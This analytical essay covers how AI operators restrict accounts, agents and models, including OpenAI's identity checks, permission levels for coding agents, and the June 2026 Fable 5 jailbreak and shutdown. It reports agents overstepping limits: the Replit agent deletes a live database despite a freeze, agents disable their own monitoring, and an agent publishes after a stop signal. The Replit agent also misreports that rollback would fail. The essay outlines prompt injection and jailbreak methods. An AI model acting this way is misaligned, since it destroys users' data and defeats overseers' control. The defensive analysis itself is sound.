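Requiring several flags before restricting an account should, in theory, protect people from occasional errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of requests at random, a user who sends 100 requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one flag but only an 8 percent chance of three or more. Real errors aren't random, though. Someone who maintains a login system writes about tokens and secrets every day, and the classifier makes the same mistake each time. Because her flags reflect her job, the fifth adds almost no new evidence about her intentions.

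OpenAI accepted many such mistakes to miss fewer attacks. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult cases, such as earlier bypasses and borderline requests. Only 37 percent of the user prompts and 24 percent of the model responses it flagged were correctly flagged. The monitor still missed 22 percent of the prompts and 11 percent of the responses it should have caught. Everyday traffic contains easier cases but far fewer attacks, so the share of correct flags there could be higher or lower.

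### A million users and 100 attackers

Even a much more accurate classifier would restrict mostly legitimate users, because malicious users are rare. If 100 of a million users are malicious, a classifier that flags 90 percent of malicious users and 1 percent of legitimate ones would flag 90 malicious users and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A flagged user is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as an average user, but more than 99 percent of flagged users are still legitimate.

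Now suppose everyone the classifier flagged is asked to take an identity check, and 80 percent of the legitimate users and a third of the attackers pass. The other legitimate users fail, lack the right documents or refuse.

| Group | Legitimate users | Malicious users | Chance that a member is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 999,900 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9,999 | 90 | 1 in 112 |
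| Flagged, passed the check | About 8,000 | 30 | 1 in 268 |
| Flagged, did not pass | About 2,000 | 60 | 1 in 34 |

With the earlier example's values (d = 0.2, r = 0.1, and one attack doing 1,000 times as much damage as one legitimate case does good), blocking the flagged group as a whole is slightly better than using the degraded mode, whose range ends at about 1 malicious user in 126. People who pass the check fall within that range, so the operator should keep some restrictions on them. They are still 37 times as likely to be malicious as an average user. For people who do not pass, blocking is better under the formula, although 2,000 of those 2,060 people have done nothing wrong.

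The result depends heavily on how often attackers are assumed to pass the check. If they passed as often as everyone else, the operator couldn't use the check to tell which flagged users were dangerous, and 2,000 people would lose service for no reason.

### Getting access back

OpenAI has since changed how it handles suspicious Codex accounts. Under the rules it published for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI may run extra safety checks on every request from an account with many recent flags, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. These checks slow down answers, so users can choose a faster, less capable model instead. Codex does not make that switch without telling the user.

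This is a milder degraded mode than automatic rerouting, because the user loses time but keeps the stronger model. The checks have no fixed end. They stop once recent activity falls below OpenAI's threshold, and new activity that looks risky extends them. An attacker can pause until the checks stop and then resume, but a security engineer whose job requires the activity that triggers them has no practical way to end them except Trusted Access. Reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button helps OpenAI improve its systems but does not lift the checks.

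The rules are stricter for developers who build on OpenAI's models. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's current guidance for the API, covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access for seven days, and requests then return an error. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

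A company can attach a safety identifier, a code for the individual user, to every request it sends to OpenAI. OpenAI can then cut off one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the entire organisation. If a company with 3,000 users has not set them up, one user who probes for vulnerabilities could cause the other 2,999 to lose access.

The threat of a shared shutdown gives companies a strong reason to add identifiers, which also improve OpenAI's evidence. The default is still harsh, because the people who lose service cannot fix the problem. OpenAI runs an additional check on individual requests from organisations for which it retains no data, probably because it has less history to judge them by.

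One advantage of a fixed period over an open-ended restriction is that it ends even if nobody answers the appeal. The operator then needs new evidence to impose another, whereas a Codex user under extra checks has to wait until the system no longer classifies their work as suspicious.

### What an identity check shows

When OpenAI launched the programme, it acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" is ambiguous. The network-software request at the beginning is equally ambiguous. An identity check doesn't remove that ambiguity, but it shows that a real person is behind the account and that OpenAI can probably find them if something goes wrong.

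Verifying a user's identity still provides useful evidence. Criminals have more reason than engineers to avoid giving their names, and users who have identified themselves have more to lose by misusing the model. But a penetration tester with a clean record can still attack a network without its owner's permission, and neither his passport nor his employer's name shows whether he has that permission.

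OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring people after they pass vetting. Verified defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A member who frequently seeks harmful functions can lose access. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that vetting will not keep out every bad actor.

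The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models and reduces refusals on GPT-6.2, but it is open only to approved organisations, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. A well-intentioned independent researcher may therefore be unable to get the full service that an employee of an approved company can use. Anthropic similarly lets organisations apply for Mythos, the less restricted version of its model.

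Individual members have also needed a physical security key since 1 October 2026. Verified accounts are valuable to thieves, and the key makes them harder for an outsider to take over. It means that the person using the account is probably the one OpenAI checked, but it doesn't show what that person intends.

These restrictions put the burden of proof on the user. There is a practical reason for this, since users have their identity documents and OpenAI does not. But the accusation is about intent, which no document can disprove, and under the assumptions above, more than 99 percent of the people accused are innocent. One subscriber complained in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a thread on the same community forum, that paying $2,400 a year was not enough without government identification and a selfie video.

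Users have little recourse if verification fails. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Some regions are not eligible. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue members because of an error in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI has handled a mass error better. On 5 June 2026 it incorrectly suspended a number of accounts. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status page, shows that the incident was resolved less than two hours after OpenAI identified the cause. A sudden wave of suspensions is easy to notice, and the operator can reverse them all at once. But when the classifier keeps misjudging a single engineer, the error looks the same as a correct detection until somebody reads her case.

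OpenAI could share the burden more fairly by having a person review any restriction that covers a whole account for more than a few days, and by restoring access automatically when its own error caused the restriction. At half an hour each, reviewing the cases of all 10,000 people in the example would take about 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the 2,000 or so who cannot pass the identity check would take about 1,000.

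### ChatGPT's age estimates

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reports that the company was under pressure from a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into the effects of chatbots on children and from wrongful-death suits brought by families. OpenAI also needed a way to keep minors out of a planned "adult mode" with erotic content.

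A model estimates a user's age from information about the account and how it is used. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person discusses. A user who gives an adult date of birth at sign-up can still be restricted, presumably because minors can enter a false one. The estimate can also change, so an adult who has used the normal version for a year may be switched to the one for teenagers.

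That version answers questions, helps with work, and carries no advertising. It reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges, and material that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. For an adult who uses ChatGPT to plan meals or write spreadsheets, d is close to zero, but a horror writer who develops scenes through role play loses much more.

OpenAI gives users the restricted version when their age is uncertain. *Building towards age prediction*, an earlier OpenAI plan, announced this rule and promised adults a way to prove their age. Wrongly restricting an adult is easier to correct than giving a 15-year-old the adult version, because the adult will notice and has a reason to complain, while the 15-year-old may welcome the mistake. The rule probably affects adults with new accounts most, because those accounts have little history to judge.

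The system misclassifies both minors and adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that it classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. People inside the company had warned that minors would therefore probably reach the adult mode. Even if a 12 percent error rate is tolerable for today's ChatGPT, it might not be once the unrestricted version contains erotica, because each minor misclassified as an adult could then come to more harm. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was also placing adults in the teenage version, and that some of them considered proving their age an invasion of privacy.

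Minors are far more common than cyberattackers, so a larger share of restricted users should be restricted correctly. If 100,000 of a million users are under 18 and the system misses 12 percent of them, it restricts 88,000 minors. With the same 1 percent false-positive rate as before, it also restricts 9,000 adults, so about nine in ten restricted users are minors. The actual false-positive rate could well be higher, because a system that sends doubtful cases to the teenage version will restrict more adults. Even at 10 percent, about half of the restricted users would be minors.

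### Proving an age

If ChatGPT mistakenly moves an adult to the teenage version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or the document. If the check succeeds, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

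This is a much better exit condition than the one for Codex, because a date of birth settles whether the user is under 18, which is the uncertainty that caused the restriction. Once a user has proved that they are an adult, the answer won't change. A security engineer who proves her identity doesn't resolve the concern that led the classifier to flag her, so her requests remain under suspicion.

The privacy objection remains. Someone who refuses to show Persona a face or a passport can keep using the teenage version, but OpenAI goes on estimating their age from their habits. Verifying ends the estimates but means giving personal data to another company. Deleting that data after a week limits how much a later breach could expose, but the user must trust a firm they did not choose.

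OpenAI offers parental controls for minors whom the system mistakes for adults. A parent who has linked a teenager's account can set quiet hours, manage some features and receive a warning if ChatGPT detects acute distress. These controls do not depend on estimating the teenager's age from behaviour, but they help only families that have set them up.

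## Coding agents with fewer tools and less autonomy

OpenAI restricts Codex and ChatGPT accounts because it has doubts about the user. A coding agent can also do serious damage while working for a well-intentioned user if it takes a step the user never authorised. An operator can reduce this risk by removing some of the agent's tools or letting it do less without human involvement.

### A freeze that existed only in words

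In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose users create software by describing what they want. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything, including eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

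The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later said it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and may not describe the real cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

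Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. The app also used one database for testing and live data, so the permissions the agent needed for ordinary work let it delete customer records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode. Replit (2025) introduced this mode in September as Plan mode. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the agent can answer questions and list tasks without changing the app's code or data. When the user clicks "Start building", the agent switches to Build mode and starts work.

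SaaStr doubted that Plan mode would enforce a freeze. The user has to select it and can end it with one click. Separating the databases offers better protection against an accident like Lemkin's, because an agent that works on a test database by default can destroy only test data.

The software engineer Jack Vanlightly describes a similar accident from a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

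### Five levels of permission

An operator can choose among at least five levels of permission for a coding agent. At a middle level, the agent can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect the live system.

| Permission | Harm that stays possible | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Bad advice, and leaked secrets if the agent can reach the network | The user has to make every change |
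| Propose changes | Flaws that the reviewer misses | The agent cannot run and test its own code |
| Act in a sandbox | Flaws in code that someone later moves to the live system, and leaks through any open connection | Tasks that need live data or outside services |
| Act with approval | Any harmful action that a person approves | Unattended work, because the agent waits for answers |
| Act freely | Anything the agent's account can do | None |

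Even at the lowest level, an agent can do some harm. With read-only access, Lemkin's agent could still have given its false advice about rollback, and a user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data.

The sandbox removes much more of the harm than approval does, but it needs maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability must be configured and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

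Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role instead:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work.
- An approver responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential step.
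- An observer can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The approver and observer roles correspond to the top two permission levels. A read-only agent suits a user acting as an operator, and an agent that proposes changes could suit an operator, a collaborator or a consultant. The sandbox has no matching role because it limits what the agent can reach, whatever the user is doing.

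Feng and colleagues treat an agent's reach and its autonomy as separate choices. An agent might run all day without supervision but have a calculator as its only tool. They also suggest that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment. An operator worried about an agent can therefore restrict its reach and let it work alone, which takes less of the user's time than approving every step.

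### When the dangerous tool is missing

An agent can break a rule only if it has a tool that lets it do so. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how much the rules and the tools each matter. They gave five models simulated office and engineering tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release, and varied three factors:

- Goal pressure adds urgency, such as an approaching deadline.
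- Constraint degradation removes the rules from what the agent can see. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle, so the surrounding software summarises the history, and a summary can keep the goal but omit the prohibitions.
- Unsafe opportunity gives the agent a working tool that it is not authorised to use.

Constraint degradation means the weakening of an agent's rules. It is unrelated to degraded modes and has nearly the opposite effect, because it removes the agent's limits without reducing its abilities.

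The main experiment tested every combination of these factors across six kinds of task, with 1,200 runs in total. The agent always had an authorised way to proceed. The researchers counted a loss of control only when an unauthorised action had a real effect within the simulation, not when the agent merely considered or attempted one. Each percentage in the table comes from 300 runs.

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
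|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow almost automatically from the definition, since an agent cannot take an unauthorised action that the simulation does not offer. They still illustrate why removing a tool is a dependable safeguard, since it works even if the model has forgotten or misread its instructions.

Agents that could see the rules still broke them in 28 of 300 runs, so clear instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49 to 61 percent when the rules were missing and an unsafe action was available.

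Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of task, all with high pressure and an unsafe action available. Agents lost control in 62 percent of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 runs with them. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare a rollback of a live system and wait for the release owner's approval. Without that rule, it carried out the rollback in all 25 runs. With a summary that kept the rules, the agents again followed them.

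The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so these rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But OpenAI has observed a similar weakness outside such experiments. Its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs until it trained them to do better. Lemkin had been working with his agent for nine days, and his freeze could have dropped out of its context in the same way, though nobody has shown that it did.

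### Showing a tool only when it is needed

Permanently removing the rollback tool would prevent the agent from helping after the release owner had approved. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose software that decides at every step which tools the agent can see. It works as follows:

1. The developer describes each tool in advance, including what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires.
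2. The software looks for a chain of tools that leads from the current situation to the user's goal. Risky tools carry a penalty, so it will accept a longer chain to avoid one.
3. It shows the agent the next tool in the chain, unless that tool is risky and the authorisation is missing.
4. If it has to hide the tool, it shows one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If there is none, it stops and asks the user.

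If a user asks the agent to summarize Dana's email about the budget, the agent isn't given the tool for sending email. If the user asks for a reply, the agent gets that tool only after the software has a confirmed recipient. This restriction matters most when Dana's email contains hidden instructions to forward the thread to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection.

The researchers first tested this with a simple program that always obeyed an injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. They recorded how often such instructions succeeded:

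| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26 | 100% |
| The ten whose descriptions best matched the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| All those it could currently use | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Only those needed and authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every legitimate task under all five arrangements. Seven real language models were tested on the last two arrangements and had the same injection rates, 25 percent and zero respectively. The authorisation steps increased average tokens per task by about 17 percent, so the lost benefit (d) was small.

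The penalty for risky tools has to be high enough to make the software take the longer, authorised route. At a low setting, the software took a short but dangerous route and stopped when it lacked authorisation, so half of the tasks that required authorisation failed. Raising the penalty prevented these failures without letting any injections through.

These results come from tasks that Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote themselves, and the 25 percent figure is the share of their test tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut. The method also depends on authorisation that an attacker cannot forge. When the researchers let injected text supply the authorisation, the success rate returned to 25 percent.

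Some of the benchmark's authorisations are weak. For example, an agent obtains approval to delete a file by reading it, which does not show that the owner consents. Replit's agent had queried the database before deleting it, so a check of this kind might well have allowed the deletion.

### What developers restrict, and what it costs

In practice, developers more often limit the agent's behaviour in simpler ways. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users and asked how they control the risks. The developers described four kinds of restriction:

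| What they limited | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | A fixed workflow in place of free planning |
| Tools and surroundings | 8 | Tools with one narrow purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 | Confirmation before the agent deletes a policy |
| Goals | 5 | Easier or narrower problems |

These counts include only people who raised each topic in an interview, so the true numbers could be higher. All 35 interviewees worked for one company and already had experience addressing such risks.

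Twelve developers said that reducing risk conflicted with preserving performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work, which continues after release because the controls need maintenance. Six said that extra checks made the agent less cost-efficient.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on which ability the developer removes. One of the 35 developers had replaced a structured keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, and found it more adaptable but less repeatable. Returning to a fixed workflow gives up that adaptability on every request, including harmless ones. Another developer described a rule that stops confidential sales data from reaching a web search. This rule affects only tasks that involve both the data and a web search.

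Seventeen developers worried that their controls were unreliable, often because another language model did the checking. Lee and colleagues also found that some developers wrote access rules into the agent's instructions. The agent could violate these rules, and one participant said they were "not really constraints."

### Do people read permission prompts?

Requiring approval seems to solve this problem by having a person make the decision. The main drawback, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, is that a developer can't start a large task and walk away. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command, so someone who left a two-hour job running over lunch might return to find that it had stopped at the first prompt.

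Approval also provides less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with 93 percent in a figure Anthropic published earlier that year. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

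Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

In the expected-loss comparison, approval left a remaining harm (r) of about 0.86, so it would beat random refusal only if it removed less than 14 percent of the agent's benefit. That is unlikely for anyone who wants to leave an agent working alone. The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers because they were not working on their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful.

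Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent.

The classifier did worse in an earlier test on 52 actions that Claude had actually attempted without proper authorisation, missing 17 percent of them. It usually missed these because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. On ordinary traffic, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions.

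Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject plans over taste as much as danger, but the figure suggests that they read them. A plan includes the purpose of the work as well as the steps, whereas a single command may make little sense to someone who has not been following the task. The pilots of flight 447 had a similar problem when they suddenly had to take over an aircraft they had only been monitoring.

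Some developers reserve manual approval for actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention, though the experiment did not test that.

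Users also remove prompts that annoy them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. An operator that requires too many approvals may therefore end up with agents that act without asking for any. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and these figures suggest that agents should request approval much less often.

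### Limits outside the model

If an agent can change the controls that restrict it, they work only as long as the agent leaves them alone. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report by OpenAI disclosing that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Operators should therefore host the controls on a system that the agent's account has no permission to change.

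A list of allowed commands is a poor substitute for limited access. Many Claude Code users had approved every command that begins with "python". Because Python is a general programming language, that rule lets the agent delete files, send data or do anything else the user's account can do. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules this broad. A read-only agent needs an account that cannot write, because an agent that is only told not to write can still do so.

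Limited access would also have contained some of the mistakes that Anthropic's classifier caught inside the company. In one case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. If Claude's own account had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if no one had recognised it as a mistake.

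Fixed permissions can't cover actions that are acceptable in one context and harmful in another. For these actions, the operator can at least make the checker independent of the agent's explanations. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's comments, which might argue persuasively but wrongly that an action is safe. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages Claude has read, where an attacker could hide instructions. As a result, it sometimes can't determine where Claude got a detail such as a job number.

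When the classifier blocks an action, the task can continue. Claude Code returns the refusal to Claude, which usually finds a safer method, so a false alarm often causes only one retry. But the new method can be worse than the original. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked that too. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions manually. If it is running unattended, it ends the process.

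### Stopping halfway

Ending the process stops the agent, but it doesn't necessarily leave the system in a safe state. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new table, copying each one and then deleting the original. If it stops after 6,000, an app that reads the old table is missing 6,000 customers, and one that reads the new table is missing 4,000. The company would be better off if the agent had finished the job or never started it.

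A database transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all, but it works only within one database and can't undo a payment or an email that has already gone out. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers, gives the example of a workflow that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. If the workflow restarts from the beginning, it may charge the customer twice. To resume safely, it needs a saved record that the charge succeeded, so it can skip to the receipt. That record could be lost, so the payment service should also recognise a repeated charge and ignore it.

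An operator can interrupt an agent at any point in such a sequence. Three of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* used time limits, which stop an agent that has run too long, regardless of what it is doing. The emergency off-switch for a fully autonomous agent has the same weakness, since it can also stop the agent partway through a sequence.

Asking the agent to stop at a convenient point is gentler but less reliable. One task in *The Missing Boundary* involved a software release that the agent was not to publish after receiving a stop signal. The agent published it anyway in 45 of the 100 runs where publishing was still possible. Most operators would want a stop that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

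A better arrangement is to revoke the agent's permission to start new steps and have a separate, simpler program finish or undo the current one. If the current step is itself causing the harm, such as a mass deletion, the operator should interrupt it immediately. Undoing a step also requires an accurate record of what happened, because a recovery based on a wrong record can do more damage than the interruption, as it did with Cruise's car.

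Rollback may not restore everything, even when the record is accurate. By default, Replit's rollback restores an app's code but leaves its database unchanged. If the agent has altered both, the older code may not work with the newer data. Users can include the test database in the rollback, but must restore the live one separately.

Replit's *Data recovery* lists a limit of seven days of history for live databases on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A Core customer who discovers a deletion ten days later can no longer recover the data this way. Restoring a live database to an earlier time can also remove legitimate changes. If an agent deletes records at noon and the company restores the 11:59 version at three o'clock, the company loses three hours of orders unless it saved them elsewhere.

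Several of the IBM developers tried to make their agents' actions reversible, though two acknowledged that this was not always possible. Reversibility is a good guide to which actions need approval. An agent can edit files under version control without asking, since the user can restore them, while a person approves payments, messages to customers and permanent deletions. The agent would then interrupt its user much less often, and the user would be more likely to read the few remaining prompts carefully.

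## How attackers respond: the Fable 5 bypass and shutdown of June 2026

Some people who use AI systems try to defeat the systems' restrictions, unlike a coding agent that deletes the wrong records. In June 2026, Amazon researchers testing Claude Fable 5 got past one of its safeguards. Three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

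### From a test to a shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other companies.

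On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm.

Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used these powers against a particular AI model. Charlie Bullock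 of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed the underlying powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

### How a partial order became a total block

Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company therefore had to disable both models for all customers. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

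An identity check would have given Anthropic a third option. OpenAI already had an identity check for security work in Codex. No company can check hundreds of millions of passports in an evening, so an operator has to build such a check before an emergency.

Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor degraded mode. Suppose 70 percent of legitimate users and 80 percent of attackers are foreign nationals. Excluding all foreign nationals gives a lost benefit (d) of 0.7 and a remaining harm (r) of 0.2, so d + r is 0.9, barely better than the 1.0 from refusing people at random. If a quarter of the foreign attackers then borrow an American's account, r rises to 0.4 and d + r to 1.1, which is worse than random refusal.

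Restricting Fable 5 by subject would have fit the government's concern better than restricting it by user. Anthropic could have sent every request about software security to the weaker Opus 4.8 while it worked on a repair. Security engineers would have lost Fable 5 for that work for a few weeks, but someone using it to write a novel would have noticed no change. This would not have satisfied the order, which barred foreigners from using the model at all, though it might have met the earlier demand to fix the bypass.

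Customers still had access to Anthropic's other models, so app users could switch to Opus 4.8 in seconds. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that called the model, directly or through a supplier, and to check their promises to their own customers before switching to another model.

### The dispute over severity

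Anthropic and the government disagreed about which abilities the bypass had exposed. Anthropic repeated the tasks in the Amazon report and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

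David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

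Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' broader claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

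The administration may have had other reasons. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

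Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that, two days before the order, Amodei argued that governments should have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed". After the order, Anthropic said it still supported giving governments the power to block or reverse releases, but only under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic has the better public evidence about the Amazon report, because it named the tasks and the other models that could do them. Officials who made stronger claims gave no comparable detail. But Anthropic was testing claims about its own model, and its account changed slightly. On 12 June it described a demonstration that found a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them. Exploit development is a high-risk use that Anthropic intends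 the classifiers to block, so a safeguard did partly fail, even if other models would have written the same code.

### The staged return

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the less restricted model, for a set of US organisations that, as Poireault reports, operate and defend critical infrastructure. Restoring this model first makes sense for a trusted-access programme, because the government knew who these users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to a column by the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for flaws in its own safeguards, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

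Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence about techniques nobody has reported. Even a 1 percent success rate would be useful to somebody who can keep trying.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the department to issue the order.

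Much of the burden of the repair fell on legitimate users, because the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged. Steptoe's columnist, who had seen Fable 5 balk at bland questions about pharmaceutical patents, found it "even touchier" after its return. That is one person's impression, and questions about drug patents probably have more to do with the biology classifier.

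### Probing the boundary

Anyone who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request, and sometimes this works. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a classifier learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and never learns it perfectly, so it always misclassifies some requests.

The safety margin limits what an attacker gains from such errors. In the earlier example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dual-use requests should score at least 60. Suppose a trick lowers any request's score by 15 points. If the operator blocks scores of 40 and above, the trick only lets through requests that should have scored below 55, all of them harmless. If the operator narrows the margin by blocking from 55 instead, the trick lets through requests that should have scored below 70, some of them dual-use.

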